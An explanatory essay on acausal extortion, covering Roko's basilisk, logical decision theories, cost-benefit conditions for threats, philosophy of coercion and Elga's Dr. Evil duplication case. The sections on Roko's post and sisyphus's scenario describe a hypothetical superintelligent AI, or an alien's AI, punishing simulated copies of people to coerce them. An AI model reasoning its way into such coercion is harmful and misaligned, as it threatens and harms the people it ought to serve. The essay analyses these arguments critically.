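# Acausal extortion by distant agents: why a threat depends on the mechanism rather than on what the agent wants

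## What acausal extortion is and where the argument began

Acausal extortion, also called acausal blackmail, is a supposed kind of threat from an agent that the target can neither communicate with nor observe. If the threat works at all, it works because each can reason about the other. The target concludes that somewhere there is, or one day will be, an agent who punishes people for refusing to do a certain thing. That agent concludes that the target would reason this way and might give in. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. It became widely known through a 2010 post on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The post's argument, now called Roko's basilisk, was mostly rejected by the blog's users. People still dispute a more general version, in particular whether it matters what the distant agent wants.

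### Threats with and without contact

In ordinary extortion, a threatener makes a demand of a target and attaches a penalty to refusal. A philosophy paper, *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015), gives an example in which Green threatens Brown with a beating to keep him out of Malibu. Brown stays away, so Green never touches him. The paper uses the case to examine what Green has done wrong, given that she has not hit anybody and is not going to. The case also shows that a successful threat requires almost nothing of the threatener, because Brown's belief about what Green would do is enough to keep him away.

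Brown has good grounds for that belief. Green has told him what she wants, he knows who she is, and she can find out whether he went to Malibu and reach him if he did. Suppose instead that Green lives a thousand years after Brown, or so far away that no signal will ever pass between them. She cannot tell him anything or hit him. An agent in that position is called a distant agent, as are agents in other branches of a multiverse and agents outside a simulation in which the target lives. Brown can still think about what such a Green would do, and she can still think about what he would conclude. Influence that runs only through this kind of reasoning, with no signal or physical effect, is called acausal.

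Acausal extortion surely can't work between most pairs of agents, and most people's first reaction is that it can't work between any. The argument for taking it seriously starts from a game without threats.

### Playing against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, gives a version with money in its article on Roko's basilisk. If both players cooperate, each gets $10. If both defect, each gets $1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. The players play once and cannot talk to each other.

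Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should choose by what its act would cause. A player who follows it reasons that the other player's move is already fixed, or at least that nothing they do will change it. If this player assigns probability *p* to the other cooperating, then cooperating brings 10*p* dollars on average, while defecting brings 15*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 14*p*. Defecting therefore brings 1 + 4*p* dollars more, whatever *p* is (own illustration, using the payoffs above and assuming the players care only about their own money). Two such players both defect and get $1 each, although both would have preferred the $10 each from mutual cooperation.

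Suppose next that the other player is an exact copy in the same situation. Both players know they will make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperation looks like the obvious choice. Causal decision theory still recommends defection. It accounts for correlations that the decision causes but not for those that already existed, so it treats the two choices as independent. Decision theorists call cases like this Newcomblike problems, after an older puzzle about a being that predicts people's choices.

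Logical decision theories are proposals for dealing with such cases. Under these theories, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. A player facing a copy of itself therefore cooperates, because both will produce the same output and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, proposed the first of these, timeless decision theory. The cryptographer Wei Dai followed with updateless decision theory, under which, in its standard form, an agent chooses a policy, a rule from observations to actions, instead of a single act. Functional decision theory came later.

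The reasoning also works if the copy is imperfect. If the other player makes the same move with probability *q*, because both run nearly the same procedure, cooperating is worth 10*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 15(1 − *q*). Cooperating is better when *q* exceeds 0.625 (own illustration, same payoffs), so a fairly loose connection between two minds is enough in this game. But the connection has to come from the decision procedure, and a player who merely hopes that the other thinks alike has no value of *q* to use.

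None of this is settled. Causal decision theory is the most popular view among working decision theorists, according to the Alignment Forum, and its rivals have gaps. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of one rival, points out that the agent has to suppose something mathematically false, namely that a function gives B for a certain input when it actually gives A. Yudkowsky and his co-author Soares do not explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under such a supposition, and they flag this as the main open question. The critic wonders why they want the agent to suppose a falsehood of that kind when it could suppose something ordinary, such as being the sort of agent who chooses A. Anyone who uses a logical decision theory to show that a distant threat works, or that it fails, is relying on a theory that lacks a method for calculating these probabilities.

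Interest in how players who cannot communicate might cooperate is older than these theories. Douglas Hofstadter called the reasoning involved "superrationality", and LessWrong's article on acausal trade recounts his example. Twenty strangers are each told that if exactly one of them asks for a billion dollars, that person gets it, and otherwise nobody gets anything. A player who expects the others to reason in the same way should ask with a probability of one in twenty. If all twenty do so, the chance that exactly one asks is about 38 percent (own illustration, assuming independent random draws). If they all ask, or none does, that chance is zero.

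Acausal trade extends this to agents who need not be alike. Each does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will return the favour, although they cannot communicate and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. Roko wrote about the possibility that an agent able to keep such a bargain, even once doing so has come to be against its interests, could keep to a threat in the same way.

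### Roko's post

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that when two agents of this kind live at different times, the later one could extort the earlier one. A retelling on the Alignment Forum uses two characters, Alice and Bob, with Alice living first. Both follow timeless or updateless decision theory, and each knows the other's source code, the exact program that determines what the other does. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. Alice can read this in the code before Bob exists. If she is certain that he will exist one day, this seems to give her a reason to leave the money, even though Bob has never sent her a message.

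Bob's decision theory affects whether he has a reason to punish Alice. Once Bob exists, Alice has either left the money or not, and punishing her cannot change that. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he would see no point in spending resources on punishment, and Alice would know this from reading his code. If he follows a logical decision theory, he can reason differently. To the extent that Alice models him accurately, she has in effect a copy of his program in her head, and her decision depends on what that copy does. Their decisions are therefore linked, like the moves of two copies of a program in a prisoner's dilemma.

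The story grants Bob several advantages. Alice can read his demand in the program in front of her and is certain that he will exist, and Bob can tell whether she complied by whether he receives the money. This last advantage makes the case only half acausal, because Alice's act physically affects Bob, although nothing Bob does physically affects her. Two agents in regions of space that can never exchange signals could not physically affect each other in either direction.

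Roko applied the scheme to a hypothetical AI that Yudkowsky had written about. This AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, which Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition. Roko reasoned that such an AI would want to exist as early as possible, because it could have prevented the harm done in each year of delay. It might therefore have a policy of punishing people who knew about threats to humanity's survival and did not give all their spare income to reducing them. The most likely targets would be people who had thought about the argument, because they had the best chance of modelling the AI well enough for the policy to affect them. The argument is called the "basilisk", after the legendary reptile whose glance kills, because it would supposedly endanger anyone who read it.

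Retellings often reverse Roko's conclusion. He had argued that an AI built to this design would punish people who had held back donations, and he concluded that nobody should build one. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post written after the affair had reached the press, stresses that he was not asking anybody to donate. When a commenter remarked that threats of torture were more likely to produce a mob with pitchforks than more donations, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob". Websites later described the basilisk as an argument that people use to raise money for AI projects, but according to the same post, they never cited an example of anyone doing so.

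Other users promptly rejected the reasoning, objecting mainly that the AI, once it existed, would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment. Yudkowsky later added that no human has the kind of knowledge of a future AI that Alice has of Bob.

### The ban and the red herring

Yudkowsky first responded with an angry comment in capital letters. He then deleted the post and its discussion and banned the subject from the site for several years. He explained at the time that the post might give people nightmares, and that it might give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on threats against people who thought about them in enough detail.

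The ban failed to keep the idea quiet. Outsiders took it as evidence that LessWrong's users believed the argument, and the users could not correct them on their own site. For several years the main account was an article on RationalWiki, whose editors had trouble reconstructing what Roko had meant. In July 2014 David Auerbach described the users in *Slate* as "freaked out" by the basilisk. But according to the Alignment Forum's article, nobody who repeated this claim had produced evidence for it beyond the moderation itself. The ban has since ended.

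Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit why he had taken Roko's post down. He wrote that it had been obvious to him that no AI acting on humanity's considered wishes would punish people in this way, and equally obvious that the benevolent goal was "just a red herring". He had automatically set that goal aside and worried about the whole class of similar scenarios. He did not think Roko's version was right, but he feared that someone might repair one of its many possible variants. Since no reader stood to gain anything from the idea, he saw no reason to leave the post up.

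People's accounts of their own past reasoning deserve some caution, especially when the episode has embarrassed them, but the record supports Yudkowsky's account fairly well. His 2010 comment quotes a line of Roko's about the benevolent AI, but the warning that follows is about "superintelligences" and "distant blackmailers" in general and doesn't depend on their being benevolent.

He had good reason to drop the benevolence, because the reasoning about source code and correlated decisions would be the same if an AI with a quite different aim replaced Bob. But in Roko's story, the target also relied on the AI's goal to work out what to do. A reader who accepts that the AI wants to exist as soon as possible can infer that it wants help with being built. Without that goal or another in its place, the threatener has no particular demand.

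### "Is acausal extortion possible?"

More than a decade after Roko's post, a LessWrong newcomer called sisyphus raised a version of the generalised worry in a post titled *Is acausal extortion possible?*. Sisyphus claimed no expertise in decision theory and asked for criticism. The post concedes that a human lacks the computing power to model a superintelligent AI, so such an AI has no reason to carry out a threat when it could simply let the human believe in one. But the threatener might instead be an alien of roughly human intelligence that commands a superintelligent AI. A human could perhaps model the alien well enough, and the AI could supply the power.

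On some branch of the multiverse, the alien has its AI simulate other branches. In one simulation, the alien observes a person who has thought that such an alien might exist. The alien resolves that unless this person takes a certain action, X, the AI will make many copies of the person and punish them. Because the copies have the same experiences as the original, the person cannot tell whether he or she is the original or a copy, and so has a reason to do X in case the punishment is imminent.

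sisyphus considered three replies to this scenario and found each of them wanting. To the reply that it is wildly improbable, the question answers that on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome occurs on some branch, it is bound to happen somewhere, and that a very large number of copies could make up for the branch's tiny weight. Another reply borrows from the debate on Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because so much is at stake. For any god who rewards a belief one can imagine another who punishes it, and likewise for any alien that demands X one can imagine another that forbids it. sisyphus answered that the demands would not be spread at random, because aliens with different final aims would tend to want some of the same means, and that in any case the reply only shows that the person faces punishment whatever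 he or she does. The last reply was a firm resolution to ignore all such threats, which would leave the threatener nothing to gain. Here sisyphus doubted that humans can bind themselves with certainty, and added that on some branches some copies would give in.

None of this specifies what X is, and one commenter asked how it could be blackmail when the person does not even know what the blackmailer wants, and how it could be rational for the blackmailer. sisyphus answered, in replies LessWrong collects in *All of sisyphus's Comments + Replies*, that X could be almost anything, from building an AI that serves the alien's values to choosing an ice cream. What the alien wants was "irrelevant to the discussion", and the danger lay in understanding the mechanism. On this view, a threatener has no use for a person who has never heard of acausal extortion, so a person who learns of it gives distant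 agents in general a reason to take an interest. The commenter replied that nobody can be coerced into doing what an agent wants without knowing what it wants.

The discussion got no further, and the commenter posted a parody of a message from the simulators, with explicit instructions. sisyphus took it as ridicule. The commenter replied that someone who worried about elaborate simulations but ignored an actual message from beyond had perhaps revealed something. The joke has a point, since the parody included a stated demand, which the alien in the scenario never made. In a later comment sisyphus reported being "no longer that scared" of the idea but still somewhat anxious, and asked for a proper explanation of why it didn't matter much. Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, wrote that about once a month the site's moderators hear from a new user with the same worry,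 and that these users often answer each reassurance with another case it hadn't covered.

The commenter and sisyphus were partly addressing different questions. The commenter was asking whether a threat of this kind could get anyone to do anything, and an unknown demand looks like a serious defect in a threat meant to do that. sisyphus had largely given up on that question and was asking whether people who understand the mechanism are more likely to suffer for it, even if they have no way to comply. The two questions could have different answers, but they are connected. sisyphus's reason for expecting punishment was that threateners have something to gain from people who understand the mechanism, and it is hard to see what they gain from people who cannot tell what to do.

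The dispute leaves several questions open. What does a threat need in order to change a choice, and must the threatener want something in particular? If countless distant agents make opposite demands, do the demands cancel, and would the target then be safe or merely without guidance? Can a person who understands the idea do anything useful about it, such as complying, refusing on principle, or declining to think about distant agents at all?

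## The parts of a threat and where the threatener's wishes enter

Tobias Baumann describes a simple threat in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob (not the pair from Roko's story) each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She tells him that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob believes her, he pays because he would rather lose $1,000 than everything, and she doesn't press the button.

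### What a threat needs

The $1,000 is the demand, and the loss of Bob's money is the penalty. Alice connects them with a conditional policy of being more likely to press the button if Bob refuses than if he pays. Bob has to foresee this policy, because he has no reason to pay if he has never heard of the button. Alice has to foresee roughly how Bob will respond to tell whether the policy is worth having. Baumann describes this as mutual prediction. An extorter who expects a refusal will not threaten, and a target is more inclined to give in if he expects the extorter to follow through.

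In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1980) distinguished threats of this kind from statements about what somebody would do anyway. A country that threatens to fight if attacked is only describing its own incentives, since it would want to fight once the attack came. Alice has no such incentive. After Bob has refused, pressing the button costs her $500 and gains her nothing. Before he decides, however, she has a good reason to bind herself to pressing it, because a threat that works gets her the money without her having to press the button. How reliably a distant agent could bind itself is a separate and difficult question, but here we can simply assume some probability of punishment.

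Philosophers have mostly discussed threats under the heading of coercion, and mostly in response to a 1969 paper by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies his analysis as follows. P coerces Q into not doing A only if P aims to keep Q from doing A and communicates a claim that P will respond to A with some unwelcome consequence. Q must also find the claim credible and refrain from doing A partly to avoid that consequence.

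A distant agent fails this test because it communicates nothing. Schelling also thought that a threat has to reach its target, pointing out that a kidnapper can't expect a ransom without a way to contact the victim's friends or relatives. Anyone who believes in acausal extortion has to hold that the target's own reasoning can replace the message.

Nozick's analysis also implies that there is no coercion if Q refuses. According to Kiener's entry *Coercion* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists agree with Nozick, but many others treat coercion as a technique that may or may not succeed. The broader usage suits acausal extortion better, since a target who refuses may still suffer the penalty.

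### When complying pays the target

Suppose that Brown has come to think that a distant agent might punish him for refusing to do something. Let *p* be his credence that this agent exists and can reach him. If so, it punishes him with probability *q* if he refuses and with probability *r* if he complies. The punishment would cost him *L* and complying would cost him *c*, both measured on the same scale. His expected loss is *pqL* if he refuses and *c* + *prL* if he complies. Complying is therefore better for him only if

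*p*(*q* − *r*)*L* > *c*

The left-hand side is the threat's leverage, which is how much the threat changes the value of complying relative to refusing. Brown's exposure on each choice is the expected punishment, *pqL* or *prL*. His exposure can be large while the leverage is zero, because leverage depends on the gap between *q* and *r*.

Say that *p* is 0.001, *L* is 10,000, *q* is 0.9, *r* is 0 and *c* is 5 (own illustration, in arbitrary units). The leverage is then 9, which exceeds *c*. Assuming that Brown only minimises his expected loss, he does better to comply, even though he thinks it 99.9 percent likely that no such agent can affect him. He would do better to refuse if his credence *p* were below 1 in 1,800.

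A large enough penalty can make up for a tiny credence, which is why arguments of this kind tend to involve enormous punishments. Schelling held that a threat meant to deter is too large only if its size makes it harder to believe, since nobody carries out a threat that has succeeded. If making Brown's penalty ten times worse also makes him think the whole threat is a tenth as likely, the leverage stays at 9.

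The economist Roger Myerson (2018) writes in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the probability of punishment after a provocation minus its probability without one (*q* − *r*). A threat therefore has to come with a promise of restraint. If Brown thinks the agent would punish him half the time even after he complied, *r* is 0.5 and the leverage falls to 4. He should then refuse, even though the agent is as powerful and as likely to punish refusal as before.

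Myerson, writing about relations between states, suggests that a weak country has trouble convincing others that it would fight, while the world's most powerful country may find it harder to convince them that it would hold back. A distant agent that could punish people with almost no loss to itself would be in the powerful country's position. Brown might accept that it could hurt him and still see no reason to expect that it would spare him if he complied.

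The threatener must also be able to tell compliance from refusal. Otherwise it cannot treat the two differently, so *q* equals *r* and there is no leverage. Baumann notes that threats are less attractive if the target can pretend to give in while sabotaging what the threatener wanted. Schelling advised attaching a threat to visible deeds instead of intentions, even if this meant penalising something harmless in itself, such as carrying a weapon.

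The target must also be able to see the difference. In 1950 the American agency in charge of Marshall Plan aid announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not settled how much each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could tell whether a given sum included a reward or a deduction. Schelling cites this as an example of an implausible threat.

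The condition for complying assumes that *p* is the same whether or not Brown complies. Under logical decision theories, *p* may depend on his choice, because the threatener may have predicted that choice before deciding whether to threaten him. Baumann concludes that if a disposition to refuse makes threats sufficiently less likely, the target should refuse even when a simple calculation favours complying.

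### When threatening pays the threatener

The threatener also has a calculation to make. Suppose that it gains *G* whenever a target does what it wants and that each punishment costs it *K*. Without any threat, some fraction of targets would do the thing anyway. Under the threat, the fraction that complies is *s*, and *D* is the increase. The threatener gets credit only for the increase, but it has to punish everyone its policy says it will punish. That includes a share *q* of the targets who refuse and a share *r* of those who comply. The policy pays only if

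*DG* > *K*[(1 − *s*)*q* + *sr*]

Suppose *G* is 50, *K* is 10, *q* and *r* are as before, and a tenth of targets would have complied anyway (own illustration). Assume also that the threatener loses nothing from the policy apart from the punishments. If the threat raises compliance by 0.2, to 0.3, the threatener gains 10 per target on average and loses 6.3, so it comes out ahead. If the threat raises compliance by only 0.01, the threatener gains 0.5 and loses about 8. It breaks even when compliance rises by about 0.14.

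If the threatener never punishes those who comply, the resources it needs for punishment fall towards zero as compliance approaches 100 percent. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a summary of Schelling's book, contrasts this with promises. Someone whose promise works has to give something up to keep it, while someone whose threat works gives up almost nothing. The threatener has this advantage only if most targets obey. If most ignore it, it has to either punish nearly everybody or give up its policy.

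The two conditions are connected because *D* depends on how many targets have reason to comply. If the leverage is less than *c* for every target, and the targets calculate correctly, none of them changes their behaviour. *D* is then zero, and making the threat can only leave the threatener worse off. A threat is therefore worth making only if some targets are better off complying, or mistakenly think they are.

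Baumann's example also shows how retaliation can make a threat more expensive to carry out. Suppose Bob is certain that Alice exists, can reach him and will leave him alone if he pays. He should then pay if there is more than a 10 percent chance that she will press the button after a refusal. If she is sure to press it, her threat makes money on average when more than a third of people in Bob's position give in (own illustration, using Baumann's figures and assuming that nobody would send her $1,000 unprompted). Baumann then gives Bob a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it in reply to hers, pressing Alice's button in effect costs her $2,500 and Bob $11,000.

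With those figures, Alice needs Bob to give in more than 71 percent of the time. Bob's choice has hardly changed, though he has slightly more reason to pay because refusing could now cost him $11,000. His button protects him by making the threat less attractive to Alice. A target who cannot reach the threatener has no such button, so one of the main things that keeps extortion rare in ordinary life is missing.

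Baumann gives three rules of thumb for when extortion works well: the threatener should stand to gain much more than it could lose, the target should gain little by holding out rather than giving in, and the punishment should hurt the target much more than it hurts the threatener. The last rule is disputable. Schelling denied that a threat has to hurt the target more than the threatener, and observed that the driver of a new car can threaten to ram an old one. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), set out to disprove the same claim about credible threats.

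The two conditions support Schelling and Slantchev. *L* appears only in the target's condition and *K* only in the threatener's, so neither condition depends on which is larger. Threatening a punishment that would hurt the threatener more than the target can still be worthwhile if the demand is easy to meet and valuable enough to the threatener. Baumann's rule is still a fair guide to which threats are easy to make, since a large *L* and a small *K* make both conditions easier to satisfy.

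### Swapping the demand for its opposite

Suppose the distant agent, Green, wants a certain river dammed and demands that Brown give 5 to a campaign for the dam. Brown has no opinion about dams but would like to keep his money. With the earlier figures, the leverage of Green's threat is 9 and complying costs Brown 5, so he does better to pay. Now suppose a different agent wants the river left alone and demands that Brown give 5 to the campaign against the dam. If this agent is as likely to exist, as likely to punish him and as good at predicting him, the leverage and cost are again 9 and 5. The threatener's calculation is also the same if each agent values the contribution at 50 and as many people would have given to one campaign as to the other without a threat.

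Both conditions contain only probabilities, costs and gains, with no reference to a dam. If all of these are equal, a threat with one demand works exactly as well as a threat with the opposite demand. In this sense, whether a threat works depends on its mechanism rather than its content. This supports part of what sisyphus said about the action X, namely that almost anything could take its place.

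The same kind of substitution is possible with the penalty. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to rewrite a scenario, replacing a threat to burn money with a different one. The model must leave everything else unchanged, including how credible the threat is, whether the threatener might be bluffing, and whether giving in would make the threatener more powerful. Credibility and bluffing affect *q*, and the danger of strengthening the threatener is part of *c*, so the instructions hold fixed several of the things that must stay equal for the new threat to have the same force as the old one.

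The relabelling argument is almost trivial mathematically, but it assumes that the numbers stay the same, and often they don't. Brown could support the dam, oppose it or keep his money, so both demands asked him to give up money he wanted to keep. But many demands concern a simple yes or no. In the example of ordinary coercion, Green threatened Brown to keep him out of Malibu, where he presumably wanted to go. If Brown prefers going by 5, an agent who demands that he go doesn't need a threat, because he will go anyway.

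The threatener's figures change as well. If a tenth of people would do something unprompted, an agent that wants people to refrain from it begins with 90 percent compliance and has few refusals to punish. With *G* at 50 and *K* at 10, an agent that raises compliance from 0.90 to 0.92 gains 1 per target and loses 0.72, so a rise of only 0.02 is enough to make the threat worthwhile (own illustration, with *q* and *r* as before). The agent that wanted the opposite needed a rise of about 0.14. Opposite demands are therefore interchangeable when the agents' figures match, but in a yes-or-no choice the figures for a given group of people will usually not match.

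### What the threatener's wishes decide

The agent's wishes still matter under the relabelling argument because they help determine the numbers, and they determine *G* directly. If the agent doesn't care what Brown does, *G* is zero, and the agent can't benefit from a policy of punishing at a loss to itself.

The threatener's wishes also affect *K*, because punishing somebody is worse for a punisher who minds doing it. Roko's AI was supposed to act on humanity's considered wishes, so it would presumably count the suffering it caused as a loss. If this raised *K* from 10 to 100 in the earlier example, the threat that gained 10 would lose 63 and no longer be worth making (own illustration). Wishes can affect *q* too. Schelling suggests that somebody might make a threat more believable by pretending to want revenge very badly, but adds that this is easiest for people who really do.

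The agent's wishes also determine which act it demands. The conditions work for any act, so an observer asking whether threats of this kind are possible can leave X blank, as sisyphus did. But a target like Brown has to know the act before he can use the conditions to decide what to do, because otherwise he has no value for *c* and doesn't know what complying would involve.

The agent's wishes also matter if it values suffering for its own sake, because punishing people then benefits it and *K* is negative. If it wants nothing else, its best policy is to punish everyone it can reach, whatever they do. Then *q* and *r* are both 1, the leverage is zero, and Brown's exposure is *pL* whichever choice he makes. He may be in great danger, but the agent is not threatening him to change his behaviour. Such an agent also doesn't care whether Brown has ever thought about it, whereas an extorter has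 a use for him only if he might respond.

An agent might enjoy punishing people and also want something from them. Suppose it gains 10 from each punishment and 50 from each act of compliance, and can punish everyone. If it punished people whatever they did, a tenth would comply anyway. If it spared those who complied, three tenths would. By sparing them, it gains 10 more per target from the additional compliance and loses 3 from the punishments it forgoes, so it has a reason to make punishment conditional (own illustration). Brown would then face the same kind of choice as with an ordinary extorter, and if his figures were the same, the first condition would have the same result. But if everyone refused to comply, this agent would still punish them all, whereas an ordinary extorter would no longer have a reason to punish anyone.

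### Threats and offers

The agent that enjoys punishment intends by default to punish everybody, but says, in effect, that it will spare those who do what it wants, which could count as a threat or as an offer. Brown's calculation does not distinguish between the two, because it has the same form for both. If an agent promised Brown a reward for complying, he would likewise multiply the value of the reward by his credence and by how much complying changed his chance of getting it. Baumann remarks that the payoffs in extortion have the same structure as those in bargaining over gains from trade. In both cases, the parties negotiate how much one of them will give up to avoid the worst outcome.

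Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing the proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two cases. A robber says he will hurt a passer-by if she keeps her valuables. People who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so refusing would leave her worse off than usual, and his proposal is a threat. A salesman says a customer will get no holiday unless she pays. That is normal for people who don't pay, so his proposal is an offer.

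Whether a proposal is a threat can depend on whether "normal" means what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning for reasons unconnected with the slave's behaviour. He then says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since the man should not be beating anybody. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient of the proposal prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

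The same rule can favour the usual course of events over the moral one. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a supplier normally sells an addict a dose for $20 and one day demands that the addict also perform some disagreeable task. Even if the supplier morally ought not to supply the drug at all, the addict would rather have the usual arrangement, and Nozick thought the new proposal was a threat.

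Other philosophers have disputed this solution. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should count only when the two baselines diverge, and proposed letting them decide every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so on Gorr's view an employer who proposes to fire those who shirk is making a coercive threat. Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline in every case. On his account, a threat is a proposal to make somebody worse off than they ought to be, often by violating their rights, and it coerces them only if they have no reasonable alternative to giving in. A police officer who tells a robber to drop the gun or be shot is a difficult case for this account. The officer may be acting properly, but Kiener reports that defenders of non-moral accounts think he is still coercing the robber.

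Harry Frankfurt objected that the usual course of events is an unstable baseline. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics handout, gives his example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. David Zimmerman argued that some offers are coercive too. An employer's offer of a pittance may improve on a destitute islander's present situation. But if the employer has also been stopping people from building boats, Zimmerman would compare the offer with what the islander could have had on the mainland.

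Nearly all of these baselines are harder to apply to distant agents. Brown has had no earlier dealings with the agent to show what it usually does, and he may share no moral standards with it that would settle what it owes him. He does know what he would prefer, but on that baseline almost any proposal is a threat. Baumann suggests comparing the proposal with what an agent would have done if it were only maximising its own utility, though he calls the idea of a default option vague.

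A more useful test for Brown is whether he would be better off if the agent knew for certain that he would refuse. If the robber had known that the passer-by would never hand over her valuables, he would have had no reason to bother her, so the robbery is extortion. If the salesman had known that the customer would never pay, she would have lost the chance to buy a holiday she wanted, so the sale is trade. The test does not depend on a moral baseline, but it requires a judgement about what the other party would have done in circumstances that never arose.

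By this test, the slave owner is proposing a trade, because he beats the slave every morning and would do so even if the slave were certain to refuse. His proposal would be extortion only if he had begun the beatings to have something to bargain with. Most people would say he is threatening the slave in either case, and that seems correct as a judgement about what he is doing wrong. But the test concerns only whether a known disposition to refuse would have removed his reason for the beatings.

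The agent that enjoys punishment resembles the slave owner who would have carried on anyway. When it spares people who comply, it is making them an offer, however monstrous the arrangement. An extorter with the same demand and the same penalty is making a threat, because it would leave people alone if it knew they would refuse. Brown's figures could be identical in the two cases, so he would have to know what the agent wanted to tell them apart.

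Stuart Armstrong, in *[Stub] Extortion and Pascal's wager*, applies the distinction to religion. He suggests that if God uses a timeless decision theory, and if somebody eventually manages to distinguish extortion from trade, people should respond to a god who offers them heaven and ignore one who threatens them with hell. He notes that the wager normally presents the fate of unbelievers as an abstract fact about the universe. A firm refusal might remove the reason for hell if hell exists to make people believe, but not if unbelievers would go there whether or not the prospect could influence anybody.

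## How a distant agent could bear on a choice here

Brown's reason to comply depended on how likely he thought it was that the distant agent exists and can reach him. If Green lives beyond the range of any signal, she needs some way to make Brown worse off for refusing. The usual proposal, which sisyphus also relied on, is that she makes copies of him and punishes them, since for all he knows he is one of the copies. Philosophers had already examined the same idea in a story about a supervillain.

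### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) describes Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that would destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message explaining that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has the same experiences as Dr. Evil at every moment, including reading this message. If Dup goes through the motions of surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat Dup well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages, and he does not care what happens to any duplicate.

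Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender. Dr. Evil remembers growing up as an evil mastermind, but Dup has the same memories, so he can't tell from his memories which of the two he is. He should therefore have a credence of one half that he is Dup. Elga compares him to O'Leary, a man who is locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten waking at one. When he wakes, he should think it equally likely to be either hour.

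Under the general principle, which Elga calls Indifference, two predicaments deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside. A predicament is a complete description of a world together with a particular person and time in it. Elga rejects as absurd the broader claim that all predicaments that feel alike deserve equal credence, even across different worlds. On that claim, people would have to think they were as likely to be brains in vats as to be living ordinary lives.

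Elga supports the principle with a thought experiment. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al, who knows the plan, and in the morning he and the duplicate wake in states that neither can tell apart. The researchers also toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads, and the result has no effect on the duplication. On waking, Al should have a credence of 0.1 in heads. His credence should be the same on the supposition that he is Al, because the toss has nothing to do with who he is. Elga's controversial claim is that Al's credence in heads should still be 0.1 if he learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

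Together, these claims imply that Al's credence is split evenly between being Al and being the duplicate. The last two make "Al and tails" and "duplicate and tails" each nine times as probable as "Al and heads". The total probability of tails is 0.9, so each tails case gets 0.45 and "Al and heads" gets 0.05. That leaves 0.05 for "duplicate and heads", so Al's credence that he is Al is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5.

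To defend the third claim, Elga changes the story so that only one of the two wakes up. The researchers put the duplicate into a coma if the coin lands heads, and Al if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so his credence in heads should stay at 0.1. If he could rely on his memories of being Al, he would have to conclude that the coin had landed heads, and the duplicate would draw the same conclusion after tails.

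Dr. Evil loses his plan by surrendering only if he is the original, because Dup has no bomb. With one duplicate, he should therefore surrender if being tortured would be worse for him than losing the plan. With *N* duplicates under the same threat, he should surrender if *N* times the badness of the torture exceeds the value of the plan (own illustration, assuming that he maximises expected value). More duplicates make the threat stronger, but Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each facing torture if it surrendered. The Force could have replied with thousands, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga admits he is uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race".

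### Weatherson's reply

Brian Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, agrees that a duplicated person should be unsure who he is, but denies that he should give each possibility a credence of exactly one half. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk because he doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to assign each slot the same definite probability. Nobody has good reason to assign a definite probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks that treating a question as a matter of risk requires such a reason, and that ignorance about one's identity doesn't provide it.

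He represents uncertainty with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Dr. Evil's credence in being Dup might run from 0.4 to 0.6, or even from 0 to 1, and his credence in being the original would cover the same range. Dr. Evil would then treat the two possibilities alike, as Elga wanted, without having to assign each a probability of one half.

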